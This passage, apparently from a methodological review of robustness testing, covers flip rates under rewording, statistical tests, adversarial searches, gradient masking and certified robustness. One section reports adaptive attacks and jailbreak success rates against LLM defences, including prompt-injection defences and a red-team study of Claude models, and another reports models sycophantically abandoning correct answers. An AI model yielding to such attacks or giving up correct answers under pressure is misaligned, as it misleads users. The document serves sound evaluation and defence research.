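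Counting only the questions a model gets right in every wording creates a different problem, because small differences in accuracy compound. If a model has an independent 96% chance of answering each of six wordings correctly, it will get all six right 78% of the time. At 86%, it will do so only 40% of the time. A 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 38-point gap in measured consistency, even though neither model is especially sensitive to wording. Thomas and Thomas avoided this by counting flips only among statements that every model had first answered correctly, and still found flip rates from 5% to 42%.

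Testing every model on the same questions is important because if each were tested on the questions it had answered correctly, the stronger models would face harder ones. Using the same questions makes the sample smaller, and each weak model in the comparison shrinks it further.

The tester should also count wrong answers that become right, and report them separately, because a single flip rate does not distinguish a model that corrects its mistake from one that gives up a correct answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found both behaviours when a user challenged a model's answer. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written working. Huang and Zhang compared each challenge with a matched run that left out the challenging line, since some answers would have changed anyway.

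### Repeating the identical input

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, two independent attempts at the same question will differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A flip rate of 18% after rewording might therefore come entirely from this randomness. Testers can measure its effect by sending the original input again, unchanged, and counting how often the answer flips.

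Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable next piece of text, but tests still need to be repeated. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial models still vary at this setting. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. All 1,000 outputs were identical when the lab used software whose results did not depend on how the server grouped requests. Faghih and colleagues chose deterministic settings to exclude sampling noise, but these settings are not guaranteed to do so for the GPT models, which run on a company's servers.

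*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini was 0.24 when the input stayed the same and 0.57 when it changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 0.09 and 0.27. These figures measure differences in text, and two different texts may give the same final answer, so the tester should score the answers to repeated inputs in the same way as the answers to altered ones.

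Repeated runs matter most for models that reason at length. *M-GATE* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy varies by a few points between runs, and varies most for these models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of text. Some of these models don't accept a temperature of zero. It is safest to run both the repeats and the altered inputs at the settings the model will have when deployed.

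Repeated runs show whether an alteration has any effect, but not which part of the alteration caused it. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a single sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of answers, so the first result is not good evidence of gender bias.

A harmless rewording used as a control should change about as much text as the alteration under test. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues used controls of matching size to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that gender and writing style affected medical advice. Of 24 combinations of alteration, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the noise from repeats, but only 2 of those had effects larger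 than that of harmless rewording. The dataset had only 100 patient descriptions, so the re-examination could have missed small real effects.

### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

The tester puts the same questions to the model under both conditions, so the results come in pairs. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, excludes every question with the same result in both conditions and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

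Suppose a tester has 400 questions and asks each one three times: in its original wording, in the original wording again, and reworded. The tester then records whether the repeat changed the first answer, and whether the rewording did:

| | Repeat changed the answer | Repeat did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording changed the answer | 10 | 30 |
| Rewording did not | 12 | 348 |

The flip rate is 40 / 400 = 10% for rewording and 22 / 400 = 5.5% for repeats. Only the 30 and the 12 enter the test. The usual formula, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives it, takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1, squares the result and divides by the sum of the counts:

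χ² = (|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 289 / 42 ≈ 6.9

If rewording and repeating were equally likely to change an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.9% of the time. So rewording probably has an effect, which the tester would estimate at 4.5 percentage points rather than 10.

When counts are small, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does so when fewer than 25 questions have differing results. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 questions, in which only the first method was right on 8 and only the second was right on 1. Nine fair coin tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 20/512, or about 3.9%, so this gap of 35 percentage points in accuracy is only just significant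 at the conventional 5% level.

Many studies instead apply McNemar's test to right and wrong answers, with one condition for each wording. This tests whether accuracy changed, and it can miss instability completely. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B lost 22 right answers and gained 22, so the test would find no change in accuracy even though correctness had changed on 44 questions. Testing for instability requires comparing one set of flips with another, as in the table above.

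Thomas and Thomas recommend a related test, Cochran's Q, for three or more wordings. A tester who makes many comparisons needs a stricter significance limit for each, because about one in 20 will pass the 5% limit by chance. *LLMAdBench* uses the Holm procedure, which orders the results from strongest to weakest and sets the strictest limit for the strongest.

### How many questions a test needs

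*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Data noise comes from testing one sample of questions rather than another of the same kind. Repeating the questions reduces only prediction noise. A tester who runs 50 questions 100 times each will know precisely how the model performs on those 50 questions, but much less about how it performs on others.

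Wang compares two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where one model solves about half. If the analysis ignores the pairing of the results, the models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A paired analysis lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that when comparing models, prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same problem) was usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of problems), so repeated attempts were often worth the money.

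For a change in accuracy between two wordings, the number of questions depends on how many results differ. Let d be the share of questions whose correctness differs between the wordings and Δ the change in accuracy that the tester wants to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to a formula published by Connor in 1987. For the 5% limit and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, it is

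N = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ².

If correctness differs on 10% of questions, detecting a 3-point fall in accuracy takes about 870 questions, and a 1-point fall takes about 7,850. Many popular benchmarks are too small to detect a 1-point fall. MATH-500 has 500 problems, and Faghih and colleagues used 152 of them.

Flip rates are somewhat easier to estimate. A rate of 10% measured on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the tester counts only changes from correct answers, the model must have answered all 400 questions correctly at first, so a model with 50% accuracy needs about 800 questions. Eight rewordings each of 50 questions give a less precise estimate than 400 different questions, because the model tends to get the rewordings of one question all right or all wrong. When calculating margins of error, the tester should therefore resample whole questions,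 each with all its rewordings, instead of treating every answer as independent.

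## What a passed test proves

A tester who asks enough questions can measure a flip rate precisely, but only for the alterations tested. How much a good result proves depends on how the tester chose those alterations.

If the tester draws alterations at random from a fixed recipe, such as fog of a stated thickness, the measured accuracy is an estimate of the model's accuracy in fog of that thickness, and may be slightly too high or too low. If the tester searches for the worst alteration within a set limit, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy within that limit.

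Suppose a classifier reads 850 of 1,000 scans correctly, and a search finds alterations that make it misread 300 of those 850. Each alteration, if fair, proves a failure because anyone can rerun the model on the altered scan and see the wrong answer. For the other 550 scans, the tester knows only that this search found nothing. Worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 scans is therefore at most 55%. A better search could lower that limit, possibly to zero, but could not raise it.

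*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry. An attacker needs only one successful attack to show that a defence can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A tester can tighten the bound by running several different searches and counting a scan as a survivor only if all of them fail on it. Averaging the results instead would let a weak search hide what a strong one found.

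Random trials can't replace a worst-case search, which looks for the rare alterations that change a model's answer. If 1,000 random alterations of a scan all leave the answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such alterations would change it.

### Gradient masking

Most searches on images follow the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that most increases the model's error. The search takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the overall change to the image within the budget.

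Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless for finding harmful alterations but doesn't remove them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. Almost any tiny change to a pixel disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it never moves. A slightly larger change would push some pixels over a rounding boundary and might still fool the model, but the search never tries it, so the tester records no failures.

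Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers had argued they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to the attacker. Some did this with steps like rounding, some with randomness, and some with calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks that worked around these obstacles cut the accuracy of six of the seven to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%, with perturbations no larger than the designers had allowed for. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs.

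Masking can also happen by accident, for example through numerical instability, so it is worth checking for even when nobody has added a defence. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

| What the tester sees | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A search that takes one large step finds more failures than one that takes many small steps | Many steps should do at least as well as one |
| A search without access to the model's internals does better than one with access | Extra information should not hurt |
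| Some inputs survive when the alteration has no size limit | An unlimited search could replace the image altogether, so every input should fail |
| Trying 100,000 or more random alterations finds failures that the gradient search missed | The gradient search should have found them |
| A much larger budget does not produce many more failures | The larger budget also allows every smaller alteration |

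Suppose a search breaks 20% of scans with a budget of 2/255, 21% with 8/255, and 60% with no limit. The classifier may look 80% accurate under attack, but the last two figures show that the search is failing, and the tester should fix the search before reporting any results. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list of warning signs is incomplete, so a search that shows none of them may still be weak.

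### Searches built for one defence

In an adaptive test, the designer studies the defence and builds the search around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, almost all of which had already passed an adaptive test.

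The original tests were described as adaptive, but designers often reused a search that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Other searches maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to whether the answer was wrong, so even a perfect search could have missed every failure. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences and that adaptive testing can't be automated. A standard package of attacks is still worth running, but the bound it gives may be very loose.

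Feature squeezing detects attacked images by comparing a model's predictions before and after simplifying an image. In an early test by its designers, Xu, Evans and Qi, it separated attacked images from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then designed a search for alterations that would evade the detector. They drew 100 images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and kept those the model classified correctly. For every one, they found an alteration that fooled the model and passed the detector.

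On the photographs, the attacked images had an average squeezing score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so they were less suspicious than real photographs by the detector's measure. The average alteration was about as large as changing every colour value by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Squeezing can still measure consistency on ordinary images, but a low score does not prove that an image is unaltered or that the answer is right.

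He and colleagues also combined three other detectors into a system that flagged an input if any one of them did. The ℓ2 norm of the alteration needed to fool the whole system rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Alterations built to pass one detector also passed another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Passing three similar tests is therefore much weaker evidence than passing three independent ones.

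### The same pattern in language models

Defences of language models are harder to test than defences of image classifiers. Tests on images have a numerical limit on how much the input may change and a clear definition of failure, whereas there is no agreed limit on how far someone may reword a request, and people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that the field may repeat image research's cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations.

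Later evidence supports the warning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them, so even an adaptive automated test can miss failures that people find.

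*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in material that a model reads, reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For the small model Qwen3 4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

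*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, against stronger models, fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. A search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 5.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Across all the attacks in the study, the success rate rose from 2.7% for Fable 5 to 8.2% for Fable 5.1, although it had fallen from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested.

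Some of the difference between the versions came from how often they answered. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts and Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Once the study controlled for this, the adaptive search's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% and 12.1%. Similarly, Qwen2.5 7B had a low flip rate because it rarely attempted an answer.

Testers don't always have the resources for an adaptive test, in which the adversary knows about the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested all but one of its defences this way and reported the remaining one separately because an adaptive test of it would have taken too many resources. Readers can therefore see which figures come from a serious search for attacks.

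### A certificate for one input

A certificate is a proof, so it gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Exact verification determines whether any harmful alteration exists within the budget, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Methods that need less computation can't always certify a safe input, so the lack of a certificate isn't evidence of failure.

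Randomised smoothing is a method of this kind that needs less computation and can be used with any classifier. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The classifier labels many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and the smoothed model returns the most common label.

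Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed answer provably stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is 1.16, and with p = 0.6 only 0.13.

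The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that give the winning answer with the observed probability p on noisy copies of the original input. Altering the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that does worst on the moved cloud divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its probability of giving the winning answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an alteration of size 0.5 reduces this probability to 0.61, so the answer still wins the vote. An alteration of size 0.64 reduces it to one half, where the guarantee ends. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works inside.

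The tester can't know p exactly and has to estimate a safe lower limit from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The radius that can be proved grows slowly with the number of copies. If the model gives the same answer for every copy, the tester can prove a radius of about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and only about 3.8σ with 100,000.

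On ImageNet photographs, using the best noise level for each radius, they found:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without any alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the provable radius but lowers ordinary accuracy. The radii are also too small for these certificates to cover even modest changes in lighting. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so raising each value by 10 of its 255 steps changes the image by an ℓ2 norm of about 15, five times the largest radius in the table.

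Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500. Later methods need less computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples for models that answer questions about images. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by building networks with a known limit on how fast their output can change, and its certificates carry no chance of error. It extends this approach to models with billions of parameters.

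An ℓ2 radius has no obvious meaning for text. One approach instead certifies a model against changes to a limited number of words by hiding random words from it. According to *CluCERT* (2025), hiding words damages a sentence's grammar and meaning, which makes the certificates ineffective against rewordings that preserve its meaning. Consistency tests most often use rewordings of this kind.

As the certified MNIST model showed, a certified answer can be stable and still wrong. A certificate on an incoming image also doesn't prove that the image is unaltered. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that alters an image beyond the certified radius, so that the altered image gets a misleading certificate of its own.

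Searches and certificates are most informative together. Suppose a tester runs both on a smoothed classifier at radius 0.5, using 1,000 scans. The certificates cover 490 scans that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier gets another 380 wrong, either from the start or after the search perturbs them, and the remaining 130 are undecided. Worst-case accuracy on these scans is then between 49% and 62%. A better search or a tighter certificate would narrow the range. The search and the certificates have to use the same model, norm and budget. At a 0.1% error rate, one of the 490 certificates may be wrong.

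### A certificate for a whole distribution

A hospital usually cares more about a model's overall accuracy than about its result on one scan. The simplest guarantee of overall accuracy requires no altered inputs. The tester labels a random sample and calculates how high the error rate could plausibly be. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* how many labels this takes. If a model's true error rate is 5%, a tester needs 179 labelled examples for an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 10%. Certifying fifty patient groups at once takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

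Such a guarantee covers only the distribution the sample came from. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists this limit among the conditions on its own certificates, which still apply to the old data after a shift but not to the new data.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to shifted data. Its model also adds random noise to each input, but it answers from a single noisy copy, without a vote. Adding noise to an original image and to its shifted version, a distance d away, produces two overlapping clouds of possible noisy images. A noisy image in the overlap gets the same answer whichever image it came from. The model's chances of being right on the two images can therefore differ by at most the share of each cloud that lies outside the overlap. For Gaussian noise, that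 share is erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1.

The next step is to average over all the images. Let ε be the average distance between the original images and their shifted versions, under the pairing that makes this average smallest. This is called the Wasserstein distance. (The perturbation budget, also written ε, limits every single input, whereas this ε is only an average.) Because the error function flattens as distance grows, the bound for a given average is largest when every image moves by the same amount. So for any shift of average size ε,

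loss of accuracy ≤ erf(ε / (2√2σ)).

For example, if half the images move by σ and half don't move at all, the average is 0.5σ. Accuracy can fall by at most half of 38.3 points, or 19.1, which is just inside the general limit of 19.7 points. For a model with 85% accuracy on unshifted images with noise added, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Average shift | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed accuracy |
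|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4.0 points | 81% |
| 0.5σ | 19.7 points | 65% |
| σ | 38.3 points | 47% |
| 2σ | 68.3 points | 17% |

The 85% also needs a margin for sampling error. If the tester measured it on 1,000 images, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 81%, and every guarantee in the table falls by about 4 points. Increasing σ makes a given shift smaller relative to the noise but usually lowers the starting accuracy.

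Computing this certificate takes much less time than certifying images one at a time, but it guarantees nothing about any particular prediction. Kumar and colleagues computed theirs for CIFAR-10 in about 25 seconds from 100,000 samples, while Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image.

Kumar and colleagues also added the noise to the settings of a transformation, such as the strength of the red, green and blue channels, rather than to the pixels. Adding 1 to the red setting doubles the red intensities, and the program then rescales the image to full brightness. Brightening the red in every image by 32% is a shift of at most 0.4 in these settings, although it would be very large in the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.8, the loss could be at most 19.7 points.

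For some transformations, accuracy can be certified whatever the size of the shift. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size when the model received only one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled to full brightness. The rescaled channel looks the same however strong the shift was. The model is robust to the shift because it no longer uses the information that the shift changes.

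### Whether real shifts meet the conditions

The certificate holds only if the correct answers stay the same under the shift, the chosen transformations can produce the whole shift, and the tester knows how large the shift is. Using the model at a different hospital can violate all three conditions.

Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two inputs with different right answers to infinity, so their guarantee does not cover concept shift, such as a hospital grading disease on another scale, or changes in how common a disease is. For example, pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans than in the NIH ones, so any pairing of the two sets must match some pneumonia scans with scans without pneumonia. The average distance is then infinite, and the guarantee no longer holds. A tester could account for the difference in pneumonia rates by certifying accuracy separately for scans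 with and without pneumonia, then weighting the two results by the new hospital's rates.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) handles changing rates directly by using the Hellinger distance, which compares how probable each case is under the two distributions. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no cases. If only the pneumonia rate changed, from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2%, the distance would be about 0.36. But if a new scanner tinted every image slightly, no new image would exactly match an old one, and the distance would be 1 however faint the tint. Kumar and colleagues reject measures of this type for that reason.

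The transformations must also meet strict conditions. Applying one twice must have the same effect as applying it once with the two settings added together, which is true of colour scaling but not of most changes between hospitals. Kumar and colleagues say their distance measures may not suit changes in weather, facial expressions or users' preferences. If even 1% of the new images cannot be produced by the chosen transformation, the average distance is again infinite.

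The size of the shift is hard to estimate. Suppose a tester compares two batches of 224-by-224-pixel X-rays, and even the best-matched scans differ by 10% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. The distance between the batches is then about 22. Cohen and colleagues used noise levels of 1 or less, so the guaranteed accuracy at that distance would be zero. Two batches from the same hospital could be just as far apart, because most of that distance comes from differences between patients.

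Gokavarapu and colleagues bound the loss without using noise, by multiplying the size of the shift by the fastest rate at which the model's error can change with its input. They still need to know the size of the shift, and they assume that the relation between inputs and right answers stays fixed. Without that assumption, the bound needs an extra term that can't be calculated from unlabelled data. Kumar and colleagues point out that the rate of change becomes extremely large for deep networks. If it were 50 per unit of distance, the bound for a shift of 0.1 would be a 500% loss, which is too large to guarantee anything.

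A tester can meet the conditions when the shift comes from a known physical change and the tester can record the same things before and after it. If a factory replaces a camera, staff can photograph the same parts with both cameras, find the colour setting that turns each old picture into the new one, and average the sizes of those settings. The new pictures must closely match the transformed old ones, and the average needs a margin of error because it comes from a sample.

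When no simple formula describes the change, a generative model can learn it from examples. Wong (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, did this for changes such as lighting and trained classifiers certified against the learned changes. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) verifies that a classifier is right on every image such a generator can produce from a given original, within a set range. The guarantee depends on whether the generator covers the changes that will occur in practice, which nobody can prove in the same way.

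Tests of this approach have been modest. The "real-world distribution shifts" benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) consists of handwritten digits slanted to one side. No certificate of this kind seems to have been published for a large current model moved between two real sites, such as two hospitals.

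## Whether perturbation results predict accuracy on naturally shifted data

Certificates cover few of the changes that occur between real sites, but perturbation results could still help a tester if models that do well on perturbed inputs also tend to do well on naturally shifted ones. Researchers can check this by running many models on both kinds of data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers built before 2024, and it mostly does not support such a link.

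### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so scores on two tests can rise together even if neither measures robustness. Taori and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that accuracy on images with altered colours almost perfectly predicts accuracy on neighbouring video frames (correlation near 0.95). When they controlled for each model's ordinary accuracy and used more carefully cleaned videos, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.5.

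They make this allowance by calculating effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the shifted set from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues took models trained on the usual ImageNet data without special robustness methods. They converted each accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), because this brings the points closer to a straight line, and then fitted a line to them.

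Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that for ordinary models, the log-odds on the shifted test are 0.9 times the log-odds on the standard test, minus 0.6. Then:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy (β) | Effective robustness (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 65.6% | +9.4 points |
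| B | 90% | 76% | 79.9% | −3.9 points |

B is slightly more accurate than A under shift. But B does worse than an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would, while A does much better, so A's training method is more worth studying. Comparing the drops in accuracy (5 points for A and 14 for B) correctly ranks A above B here, but that method can also mislead, because an ordinary model on this line loses 14.4 points if it starts at 80% and only 10.1 if it starts at 90%.

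A hospital choosing between A and B should still take B, because it gets more shifted scans right. Effective robustness is useful instead for finding out whether a training method or a test score adds anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

A method can also raise effective robustness by making the model worse at everything. Relative robustness guards against this:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model produced by applying the method to model f. Suppose A came from an ordinary model with 88% standard accuracy and the 76.7% shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The method then gave A an effective robustness of 9.4 points, but its relative robustness is 75 − 76.7 = −1.7 points. Anyone using the model on shifted data would have been better off without the method. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to have positive values of both.

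### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones and 86 that used a method meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or training on corrupted images.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tests models on seven natural shifts. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in varied scenes. Two more sets consist of single video frames, and another two use the nearby frame on which the model does worst. The last, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

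For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The fitted line explained almost all the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and one of the two sets of single frames, and 83% on the other set. To improve on this prediction, a perturbation test has to explain the small remaining variation or the deviations of models built in unusual ways.

On ImageNetV2 it explained almost none of those deviations. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with results on corrupted images and −0.05 with results under attack. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. A second calculation in the same study gives nearly the same figures for ImageNetV2 and covers all seven shifts:

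| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames, first set | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, second set | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst nearby frame, first set | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst nearby frame, second set | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Two of the models differed greatly in robustness to perturbations but only slightly in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Averaged over several weak attacks, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 21.2%, while that of one adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255 fell only from 47.9% to 47.0%. The adversarially trained model's standard accuracy was 28 points lower, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only about 2 points higher (1.35 compared with −0.77).

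Some single perturbations predicted effective robustness better than the averages did. Results on brightened images had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. But these are among the highest values from more than 40 perturbations, and the best of many correlations usually looks stronger than it is. The correlation also doesn't show that robustness to brightening causes robustness to new photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the same network without that training.

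A similar check on colour saturation gave the same result. The model trained on altered saturation lost 1 point when saturation changed, while a baseline model lost 12. On video frames, the two models lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

Averaging over corruptions also hides opposing effects. Models that did unusually well on altered contrast did unusually badly on the worst video frames, with a correlation of about −0.6 on the first set. A tester who chose a video model by its contrast results alone would have tended to choose the wrong one.

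Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and on ImageNetV2 it gained at most 2.1 points of effective robustness. It did not always help, since one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Video frames and drawings

The high correlations for attacks, 0.84 and 0.70, come from the two tests that use the worst nearby frame. For each chosen video frame, the tester also checks the ten frames before and the ten after, and counts the model as right only if it is right on all of them. These frames look nearly the same to a person. The test is a small worst-case search, like an attack, except that a camera produced the alterations.

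Adversarially trained models did well on effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on the first set and 4.9 on the second, but they often lost absolute accuracy. Among ResNet-50 variants, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so the network without adversarial training usually got more of the worst frames right. Attack results can help a tester predict which models will give steady answers on video, after allowing for accuracy, but they are a poor reason to prefer an adversarially trained model.

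Adversarial training succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Three adversarially trained models improved in both effective and relative robustness. The best had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than that of its counterpart without adversarial training. These models also had a component for removing noise inside the network, which may explain some of the improvement. A fourth model, trained with a related method called AdvProp, reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any model without extra data.

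A few adversarially trained models do well on drawings, but across the whole collection, the correlation between attack results and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.30. A tester therefore can't use the results from those few models to justify ranking others by their attack scores.

### Whether resistance to attack survives a shift

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that resist attack on their original data also resist attack on new data. It covered 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained, in about 60,700 evaluations. It measured resistance as accuracy under attack, first on the original test data and then on 23 changed versions of it (natural shifts and common corruptions). Separately, it used the original data to test the models against six kinds of attack that were not part of their training.

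The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Models | New data, familiar attack | Original data, new attacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

Li and colleagues' main results are the averages, 18, 31 and 24. The first column matters more for a model that is moved to another site, and it gives a different order. The ℓ2 models have the worst averages only because they did so badly against unfamiliar attacks.

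Despite these losses, resistance on the original data predicted resistance on new data well. For most shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The link was weaker for noise, fog, altered contrast and some natural shifts, including ImageNet-A. The lines also rise slowly. For a model with perfect resistance on its original data, they would predict only 66%, 71% and 43% accuracy under attack on new data in the three groups. For fog on ImageNet, 10 more points of resistance on clear images would add only about 1 point in fog.

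Li and colleagues conclude that progress brings diminishing returns, because the most resistant models lose the most resistance. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model's resistance fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across new data and new attacks, while a much weaker model's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. However, both models kept about the same proportion of their resistance, 57–58%.

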